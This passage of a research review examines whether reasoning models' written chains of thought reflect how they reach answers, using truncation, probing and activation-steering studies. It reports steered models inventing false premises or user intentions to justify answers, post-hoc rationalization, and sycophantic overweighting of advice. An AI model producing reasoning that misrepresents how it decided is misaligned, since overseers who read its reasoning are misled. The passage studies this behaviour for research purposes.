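Scalena and colleagues then tested whether text before the boundary mattered more than text after it. They took gpt-oss-20b's chains for a mathematics competition and changed some of the numbers by up to 5. When they cut the chain at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers that remained, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the full chain and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

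The comparison is somewhat uneven because the model still had all of its correct working from before the boundary in the second condition, but only damaged working in the first. The 72% also means that changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers, so the model was using the later text to some extent.

### Recoverable, stable and decided

Researchers disagree about what should count as already having an answer. *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a model gets the right answer when it continues freely from an unfinished reasoning chain. For most models, Wang and Zhu counted the answer as recoverable if at least six of eight continuations were correct. Across five model configurations and three benchmarks, 52% to 88% of the tokens came after the answer became recoverable.

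After Qwen3-32B had written 10% of its chain, the answer was recoverable for 70% of mathematics problems, but forcing the model to answer immediately produced the correct answer for only 34%. When the problem was to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, for example, all eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50.

A model that continues freely can keep working on the problem. This is a simpler explanation of Wang and Zhu's results than their conclusion that models know the answer before they can say it. On the mathematics test, the continuations were about as long as the rest of the original chain. Similarly, a pupil who has written the first line of a long division will probably get the right answer if you let her finish, but she may not have it yet.

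One of their own checks supports this explanation. On the mathematics test, starting again from the question did almost as well as continuing from the first 10% of the chain. The answer was therefore "recoverable" before the model had written anything, in the sense that the model could solve the problem. On GPQA-Diamond, starting again scored 14 to 20 points lower than their method of continuing from partial chains, so the early reasoning did help there.

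An answer can have three distinct properties at a given point in a model's reasoning. It is *recoverable* if the model can reach it from that point. It is *stable* if the model gives the same answer every time it is forced to answer later. It is *decided* if the model would keep it even if the remaining reasoning turned up a good reason to change it.

A model's answer can stop changing even though later text could still have changed it. If a football team scores in the 60th minute and wins 1–0, the score stays the same for the last half hour, but the other team could have equalized at any time. You can only tell that the goal was the last one once the match is over. Datta and colleagues' last change of answer can also be identified only in hindsight. By definition, no text after that point changed the answer, because any later change would have moved the point.

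Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, forced an answer from Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens and found that 54% of its thinking on a hard set of problems, and 64% on a more varied set, came after the answer had stopped changing. Stopping each chain at that point would have preserved every answer, but a user can't know in advance that the answer won't change again. Stopping as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, a span of about 4,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points.

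### When models follow the last line

Some experiments find hardly any early commitment. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave 200 grade-school mathematics problems to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model without special training in reasoning, and asked for an answer after each step of its reasoning. The model was right 2% of the time after the first step, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the full chain. It already had the correct answer after the first step on only 3.5% of the problems it eventually got right. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 4.1%.

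These figures are lower than the others partly because they measure something narrower. An answer that became fixed after the second step wouldn't count as early commitment, and neither would a wrong answer that the model held from the start. But the figures suggest that the model was working the problems out as it wrote. If it already had the answers and was only explaining them, it should have been correct much more often after one step.

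Garcia's main finding is that corrupting part of a chain to see whether it matters can mislead when the chain states its final answer. He corrupted the last third of standard worked solutions, which ended with a line such as "The answer is 24", and Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When he removed that line and kept the rest, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original drop therefore came from changing the stated answer, not from damaging the calculation.

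He also varied the reasoning and the last line separately. The 3-billion-parameter model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was wrong and the last line was correct, but only 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct and the last line was wrong. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the model followed a wrong answer placed at the end of the reasoning 59% of the time, but followed one placed before the question 2% of the time.

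Larger models were often less easily misled. In Garcia's main comparison, Qwen 2.5-7B always followed the wrong last line, while the 32-billion-parameter version did so 1% of the time. But size wasn't the only factor, because two 14-billion-parameter models from different families followed it 30% and 48% of the time.

The same problem could affect truncation experiments. Suppose a model writes "so the total is 42" halfway through its reasoning and spends the rest checking. Every later forced answer may be 42 because the model has committed to that answer, or because it is copying the most recent total. The sentence at Scalena and colleagues' boundary could often be the first to state the result, in which case changing its numbers may change the answer directly. Researchers could test this by removing stated answers from the chain before forcing one. But copying can't explain answers that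 are already the same before any reasoning, which were common in the school science tests and in Datta and colleagues' tool choices.

### Why the results differ

How early a model's answer stops changing depends largely on the task. A model can often answer a history question from memory, so its forced answer may be right before it has written anything. A small model that has to add up the cost of several purchases may need to write down each subtotal. Difficulty also depends on the model, which would explain why R1's answers were available earlier than those of the smaller models trained to imitate it on the same questions.

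On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues found almost no performative reasoning in R1, while Wang and Zhu found that 61% to 67% of tokens came after the answer was recoverable. Both can be true, because Boppana and colleagues measured whether the text lagged behind the probe. If a model works out an answer, states it halfway through and then checks it, the text and the probe can agree throughout, even though half the chain comes after the answer.

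Scalena and colleagues disagree with Boppana and colleagues about whether the model or the difficulty of the task matters more. They included only chains in which reasoning had improved the answer, which excluded any question the model could already answer correctly without it. This probably removed many of the easy recall questions that produced the strongest effect in the other study. Their boundaries therefore describe when an answer forms during useful reasoning, and can't be used to estimate how often a model has its answer from the start.

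*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), a larger comparison of nine models on seven benchmarks, suggests that the combination of model and task matters. At each step, Li, Yang and colleagues checked whether a model's activations indicated the correct answer and whether the text had already stated it. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. They found that the benchmark made more difference than the model, but on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, agreement ranged from 13% to 92% between models.

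All of these experiments except Lanham and colleagues' used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many of the models were small. The percentages may be quite different for the strongest commercial models.

### Checking an answer or justifying it

Text that a model writes after its answer has stopped changing can be a real check, though it is easy to mistake for justification. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and it then checks its work, correcting half of its mistakes and never changing a correct answer. The check cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, but in the 95% of cases where the answer stays the same, it seems to have done nothing.

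There is evidence that later reasoning sometimes corrects a confident answer. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python code. The probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, the reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed. If the question had been about Python 2, the same check would have left the answer unchanged and looked like padding.

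Later reasoning can also introduce errors. Wang and Zhu looked at 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong with its full chain of reasoning but right when they stopped it early and took the most common answer from several continuations. In all 29, the full chain had reached the correct answer and then replaced it, which shows that the model hadn't committed to that answer when it first wrote it.

Much of the later text seems unnecessary for getting the answer right. Li and colleagues found that 58% of the mismatches between activations and text came from steps where the model kept writing while its internal signal barely moved. They call these steps "confabulated", which describes their timing and doesn't imply that they contain anything false. Replacing these steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

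Lorup reached a similar result by training Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct solutions. The retrained model used a third fewer tokens with nearly the same accuracy, and 86% of the thinking removed had come after the answer stopped changing. But when he let both models think for up to 80,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of 1,276 hard problems. Some of the removed thinking had apparently been useful on the longest problems.

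Scalena and colleagues also warn against treating text after the boundary as useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help it answer a follow-up question. Their method detects only effects on the final answer.

A better way to tell checking from justification is to insert a mistake into the model's chain of reasoning and let it continue, as Lanham and colleagues did. In the Huhulian problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model multiplied 30% by 20%, got 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% wasn't one of the options. It had relied on its working without checking it against the question. On the easiest science test, inserted mistakes rarely changed the answer, but this could mean either that the model corrected them or that it ignored its working. To find out which, researchers would have to look for any mention of the mistake in the text that follows it.

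## Whether an answer readable inside a model is already a decision

If deleting a model's reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, whatever the model computed beforehand was probably enough to produce that answer. Several research groups have looked for this early answer in the model's activations. They train a probe to predict the final answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning, then steer the model along the direction the probe uses. Even if the probe works and steering changes the answer, the model may not have decided before it wrote anything.

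### Reading the answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small open-weight models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. The prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the models' activations at the final colon.

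At any one layer, these activations form a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers averaged the vectors for the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

This is a *difference-of-means probe*. If the vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no", w would be their difference, (2, 0). For each new question, the researchers measured how closely its vector pointed in the direction of w and took a closer match as predicting "yes".

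They scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answers "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen question it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The tasks were to spot anachronisms (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone), draw conclusions about the order of three objects, judge whether behaviour is acceptable, and judge whether a statement about sport is plausible.

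| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

The probes did worst on logical deduction. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65% to 90%, its largest gain on any task, so the model was probably working out many of those answers as it wrote.

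The probe must be detecting more than the correct answer to score this high. Qwen 2.5 7B got 87% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe separated the model's "yes" and "no" answers almost perfectly. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would have failed on most of the questions the model got wrong.

### Pushing the answer the other way

To steer a model, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to its activations at every token after the prompt:

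x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". In the two-number example, an α of −1 moves the average "yes" vector, (3, 1), to the average "no" vector, (1, 1). The researchers tried values up to 20 in each direction.

A large enough push in any direction could damage a model's reasoning, and a model guessing between two options would change about half its answers. The researchers therefore also tried random pushes of the same length at right angles to w. The share of answers these changed levelled off at around 50%, but pushing along w always changed more. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random pushes affected them less.

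Some of the reasoning that came with the changed answers was confabulated. When the researchers pushed a model towards calling a statement about Lionel Messi plausible, it wrote that he was a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow, which Cox and colleagues call *non-entailment*. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

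A single response could also have both faults. Cox and colleagues used another language model to classify the responses. In a random sample of 200, it classified 108 as having both faults, 47 as having only false premises, and 40 as having only a conclusion that didn't follow. Responses with both faults became more common as the push got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably reflect damaged reasoning.

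Cox and colleagues argue that damage can't explain everything, because choosing a false premise that fits the new answer takes some competence. They also argue that in the limes response, the answer changed even though the written reasoning didn't lead to the change. But they were still pushing when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed only the last few words. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a decision that already existed. Stopping the push just before the final answer would help settle the question.

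The direction may also represent something less specific than an answer. When the researchers translated w back into words, they mostly got general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. The direction may encode that something about an iPhone at Iwo Jima is impossible, and an observer can predict the model's answer from that.

Another study, *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs*, reports similar effects in three model families. It found a direction in the models' activations at the end of each answer option that tracks whether the model treats that option as correct. Steering along this direction made models write confabulated support for the option the researchers chose. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

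Cox and colleagues had much less success with the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even there, steering along w changed barely more answers than steering in a random direction. They suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

### Steering a model into using a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, succeeded in steering reasoning models. They studied whether a model would call a tool (outside software such as a weather service). Before the reasoning began, their probes predicted this choice with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The predictions got worse about 5% of the way through the reasoning and recovered by the end. The first and last predictions agreed in over 80% of cases.

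They built their steering vector in the same way, subtracting the average activations before "no tool" responses from the average before tool calls. These are the percentages of choices that changed under the strongest push, with 100 examples in each condition:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards a tool call | Pushed away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
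| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the choices.

In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was one for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that the tool couldn't play music, and told the user so. With steering, it again wrote that the user wanted music, not a volume change. It then reasoned that the user might be asking for the song, that the function was set_volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100, which it did.

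Because the researchers caused the tool call, the model's weak argument for it looks like a rationalization of a choice already made. But their intervention acted on every token, including those in the argument, so it could instead have produced a bad argument that then led to the choice.

Steering changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's choices on When2Call when the model reasoned before answering, but the same steering changed only 29% when it answered without reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning contributed to the changes. If steering had replaced a decision made beforehand, switching off the reasoning should have made little difference. A long chain of reasoning may make steering more effective by giving it more tokens to act on.

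Two other language models judged how steering had changed the responses. They agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool on When2Call, and found invented facts, settings or user intentions in 53 of them. Some invention may be unavoidable, because a tool call usually needs details such as a location, which the model has to fill in if the user hasn't given them. When steering stopped Qwen3-4B from calling a tool, the most common change was longer deliberation. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, it produced lengthy reasoning about whether it also needed the state, then asked the user for more information.

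Cox and colleagues' weak result with GPT-OSS 20B may partly reflect their method. Esakkiraja and colleagues left that model out of their own steering experiments because they thought its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token, called for a different technique.

### Predicting a decision before it exists

The night before the interviews, someone who knew that Ruth and the hiring manager had gone to the same university might have predicted that Ruth would get the job. The manager hadn't met either candidate, so she hadn't decided anything. Likewise, an answer is *decodable* if an observer can predict it from a model's activations, whether or not the model has settled on it.

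*Causal influence* requires that changing the activations changes the answer. If a colleague praises Owen to a hiring manager and he gets the job instead of Ruth, the praise had an influence, but this doesn't show that the manager had already chosen Ruth. A model is committed to an answer only if it resists good reasons to change it.

Some answers are predictable from the question alone. When2Call includes prompts that list no tools, so a probe could predict "no tool call" for those by detecting that the list is empty. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with a classifier given only the text.

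Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, compared how well probes could predict Qwen3-8B's choices before and after its reasoning. The model had to choose whether to speak or stay silent at various points in a group conversation. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 they got from the text alone. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976. They also trained a version of the model to choose immediately. At the same point in the prompt, before any reasoning, a probe predicted that version's choices with an AUC of 0.997, so their method could detect an early answer when there was one.

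This is good evidence that Qwen3-8B formed its choice while reasoning, at least on this task. The 0.976 figure is less informative because by then the activations also reflect the text the model has just written, which may include its conclusion.

### When a probe reads the next word

Suppose a model solving a mystery writes, "It could be Blake, but Blake was abroad, so it was Avery." Just before it first writes "Blake", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. A probe at that point might detect "Blake" and give the impression that the model has chosen the wrong suspect.

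Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether a readable answer is already a decision, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, in reasoning chains where it hadn't yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the name the model would write next and another to predict its final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% and 24.0%.

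The final answer became readable only just before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after. A researcher who saw only the rise might have concluded that the model was making its decision then.

When Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations, the probe's accuracy rose to 97.5%, or to 31.7% with a signal one tenth as strong. This suggests the probe wasn't simply too weak to find the answer, though it could have missed a fainter signal or one in a different form. The puzzles had to be worked out, and the probe was also at chance before the reasoning began, so the model may have had no answer to find.

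Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the option the model would mention next beat its baseline by 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%.

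Knowledge questions may allow an early answer where puzzles don't, which would fit the earlier results from forced answering. But Han and colleagues also changed the model, the type of probe and the positions they tested. They tried to separate these factors, but some of their probes failed to learn, so they couldn't tell which one reversed the result.

This problem mostly affects probes used partway through a chain of reasoning. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. probed the model before its first word of reasoning, when it was usually about to describe the question rather than name an answer.

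Han and colleagues also showed that activations can control what a model writes next without affecting its conclusion. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one candidate, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from just before it mentioned another. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when nothing was replaced. The test was exploratory, and they hadn't set a threshold in advance for what would count as no effect.

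### Finding a state or creating one

Steering may change an answer by altering a state that the model already uses, or by creating one that it would never reach by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions, including ones based on differences between means, often push activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but they show that in small artificial networks it can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use and still produce the behaviour the researcher expected.

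In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose a stricter test that checks whether later steps use the altered value correctly. Suppose a model's running total is 12 and a researcher changes its internal value to 15. If the next instruction is to add 4, the model should get 19, and if it is to double the total, the model should get 30. An intervention that only made "19" more likely would give 19 in both cases.

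Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state and found an edit that passed this test. After this edit, a model applied the next operation to the altered state 80% of the time on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% after random edits. When they changed the operation, the result changed to match.

A standard form of steering gave a different result on tasks such as translating words from English to Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the natural change in activations in one model and 26 times as large in another. They had almost no effect when shrunk to the natural size. A steered model can therefore give the right answer without using the activations it would normally have used.

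The tasks and vectors were different, so the result doesn't prove that Cox and colleagues created the answers they steered towards. But by their formula, an α of 1 equals the average gap between "yes" and "no", and in the Messi example they used an α of 8 at every token. They changed some answers with an α of 2, but their values went up in steps of 2, so they never tried the natural size of 1.

A failed attempt at steering can be equally hard to interpret. According to *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe could distinguish correct from incorrect chains, but mixing in activations from a correct chain didn't repair an incorrect one. The paper concludes that the signal is a symptom of the error, not a cause. But an equal mixture reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 0%, so the edit broke the model and can't show what the signal normally does. Han and colleagues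 drew no conclusion from their own failed steering, because the method changed none of 400 answers even when they applied it right where the model gave its answer.

### Telling an inclination from a decision

A model's own answer probabilities are more direct evidence of its preference than a probe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated the log-odds of "yes" against "no" at each token of a response. They counted the model as committed once the log-odds favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88% confidence, and didn't reverse before the answer appeared. When Qwen3-4B was asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, it committed an average of 17 tokens before answering. Steering shifted the log-odds but didn't reliably change the model's written answer.

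A probe can also find relevant information long before this preference settles. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the carried digits in an arithmetic problem from the prompt onward, while the model's answer when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end.

But a stable preference isn't necessarily a decision. Cox and colleagues came closer to testing for a decision by editing correct chains of reasoning so that they supported the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUC of 1.000. Deleting the model's reasoning changed 6% of its answers, but the edited reasoning changed 78%. On social norms, the AUC was 0.998, and the edited reasoning changed only 14%.

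The early answers were therefore about equally readable on the two tasks, but arguments changed them much more easily on anachronisms than on social norms. The model seems to have had only an inclination on anachronisms. It may have been more committed on social norms, or the edits there may have been less persuasive, since inserting a false date is easier than making rudeness sound acceptable.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read which answer was coming. He examined six runs in which Qwen3-8B correctly chose "drive", and in five of them the reading just before the answer was "walk". Either the model leaned towards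 "walk" and switched very late, or the reading did not reflect a decision at all, but six runs are too few to tell.

Researchers could distinguish an inclination from a decision by varying the strength of the opposing evidence and applying the weighting rule used for people. Let L₀ be the model's log-odds on its early answer, measured by forcing an answer before any new evidence arrives, and let g be the weight it gives to opposing evidence. An inclination raises L₀ but leaves g at 1, while a commitment lowers g, so the model gives opposing evidence less than its full weight.

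The point at which the answer flips isn't enough to distinguish high initial confidence from a tendency to discount evidence. A model with starting log-odds L₀ = 8 and evidence weight g = 1 flips when the opposing evidence reaches 8, and so does a model with L₀ = 2 and g = 0.25. But each extra unit of evidence lowers the log-odds by 1 in the first model, which started out very confident and weighs evidence normally, and by only 0.25 in the second, which discounts it.

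Researchers would also have to check how the model weighs evidence that supports its early answer, since a low g could mean that it uses all evidence badly. They could use a task where the strength of the evidence is known exactly, such as judging which of two urns someone is drawing balls from. If one urn is two-thirds red and the other one-third red, each red ball drawn doubles the odds that the balls are coming from the first urn.

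Steering could then test whether the early activations cause the discounting. Before the reasoning starts, researchers would steer the model towards the other answer, keeping the change within the natural range of its activations, and then stop steering. If this only changes the model's inclination, L₀ should change but the evidence weights should not. If it creates a commitment, the model should start discounting evidence against its new answer, including evidence it would otherwise have accepted.

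## How a stated answer affects later judgement in people and models

Once a language model has written an answer, that answer can affect what it writes next, even if the model wasn't committed to it beforehand. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working them out first. The models usually answered first and explained afterwards. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 isn't prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is 9,685, and 9,677 is prime.

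When asked separately about the false claims they had made, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The models could therefore have avoided many of these claims, but made them because they fitted a wrong answer they had already given.

Reasoning models are less exposed to this problem because they write their working before their answer. They can also drop an answer they have already written, as R1 did when it identified a question as being about Python 3. But the 2023 experiment does not show how much harm the written answer did. If a model's activations already favoured "not prime", they could have produced both the wrong answer and the false multiplication. To isolate the effect of the written answer, researchers have to ask the same question again, once with the answer visible and once with it removed.

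### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked it about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and recorded the probability it gave each option. In a second message, they asked for a final answer and showed the model either its first answer or "xx" in its place.

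The second message also gave advice supposedly from another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose what it recommended. They asked Gemma 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of conditions. The design wouldn't work on people, who would remember their first answer whether or not anyone showed it to them.

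Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. With the answer visible, it changed only after opposing advice, in 39.2% of those cases. With the answer hidden, it changed 85.0% of the time after opposing advice and almost never after supporting advice. These averages imply that it changed about 12% of the time when it had neither its first answer nor any advice. Those changes came from randomness in how a model picks words and from the different wording of the second message.

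Showing Gemma its earlier answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Gemma had produced the answer from the question, which was still visible, so the answer added no new information. The increase is therefore a choice-supportive bias.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was copying its earlier answer without using the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was using the question. It still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, perhaps partly because of the advice.

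Another possible explanation was that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts they have to recall. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so Gemma didn't have to recall anything. The bias was about as large as before. Gemma changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 33.2% of the time when it wasn't.

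The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed a visible answer 33.2% of the time and a hidden one 31.3% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Seeing the answer therefore made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

A good reasoner would give more weight to someone else's answer than to a record of its own. If you decide that a photograph shows a crow and later find a note in your handwriting saying "crow", the note tells you almost nothing as long as you can still see the photograph. A note from a friend who looked at the same photograph is better evidence, because she might have noticed something you missed. Gemma had some reason to discount the other model's answer, since the prompt said that model's accuracy was unknown, but it had no reason to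 become more confident after reading its own answer.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. Their experiment shows that the label on an answer affects the bias, but it doesn't show that Gemma has anything like a motive. Training text is full of people who stand by what they have said, and a model could reproduce that pattern without having a motive.

Some evidence suggests that people also need access to their earlier choice for it to affect later judgement. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which people chose between two items they had rated about equally. Afterwards, they rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower, but only when they correctly remembered which they had chosen. The same was true of patients with amnesia.

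This kind of experiment can exaggerate the effect of choosing. If someone rates two paintings 6 out of 10 but slightly prefers the first, she will probably choose it, and may rate it 7 next time even if choosing it didn't change her preference. She may also remember a choice more easily if it matches her taste. Hiding a model's answer avoids both problems because the researchers decide which answers are visible.

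### How much should advice count?

To judge whether Gemma gave advice the right weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Let c be the model's initial confidence in its answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, the new confidence should be

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The probability that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the probability that the model is wrong and the adviser right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The disagreement leaves only these two possibilities, so the model's confidence should fall to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. It should be less sure but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06),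 or about 0.90.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but about 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. These are averages over many questions and levels of accuracy. At these rates, opposing advice in the example would lower confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, which is low enough to reverse the answer, instead of 0.63. Supporting advice would raise it to 0.91 instead of 0.90.

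An ideal observer would switch only if the adviser's accuracy were higher than its own confidence. Gemma switched far more readily. It changed its answer half the time at a confidence of 0.92 when the adviser was 60% accurate, and at 0.96 when the adviser was 70% accurate. Even when the adviser was 50% accurate, no better than chance on a two-option question, Gemma changed its answer half the time at a confidence of 0.77.

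The next table gives the average gap between each model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean the model was overconfident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
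| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

A visible first answer made the two Gemma models overconfident, and opposing advice made them underconfident. When both were present, the two biases largely cancelled out. Hiding the first answer may therefore make a model's judgement worse if an objection comes next.

Seeing its own answer did much less to keep GPT-4o from changing it after opposing advice. With no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer 35.2% of the time when the answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 87.9% and 83.8%.

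OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed its answer 42.6% of the time when that answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible. Reasoning before answering evidently didn't remove the bias, although the researchers tested it on only 150 questions per condition and couldn't measure its confidence. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

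In the weighting rule used earlier for people, a visible answer raised Gemma's starting log-odds L. But the weight on opposing evidence, g₂, was greater than the weight on supporting evidence, g₁. This looks unlike confirmation bias and is the reverse of what Talluri and colleagues found in people watching moving dots. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't test whether a visible answer increases g₁, because Gemma was already almost certain in those cases.

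The comparison with people is loose, since people judged a cloud of dots, while the models received advice that could explicitly contradict their answers. Developers often train models using human ratings, which can reward deference. Kumaran and colleagues think this may explain part of the result, but point out that *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to go along with what others tell them, should also make a model overweight advice that agrees with its answer.

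The ideal observer may give supporting advice too much weight. It treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of Gemma's, but according to the prompt, the adviser had learned from exactly the same dataset. Shared data can lead both to the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence. Gemma may therefore have overweighted supporting advice by more than the comparison with the ideal observer suggests.

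The same pattern seems to hold beyond geography. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers to general knowledge questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice it received and whether it could see its first answer. The fitted model predicted Gemma's behaviour well on multiple-choice mathematics problems.

### Writing an essay and coming to agree with it

An answer is short, and the model presumably had some reason to give it. Researchers have also tested what happens when people or models argue for a position that someone else chose for them.

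*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people are supposed to feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. They can relieve it by changing a belief. In a standard test, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. According to the theory, students who felt free to refuse should become more favourable to the fees because, unlike students who had to write the essay, they can't blame the instructions.

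Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this test for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, one about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin by rating him on four questions. It rated him higher after a favourable essay and lower after an unfavourable one.

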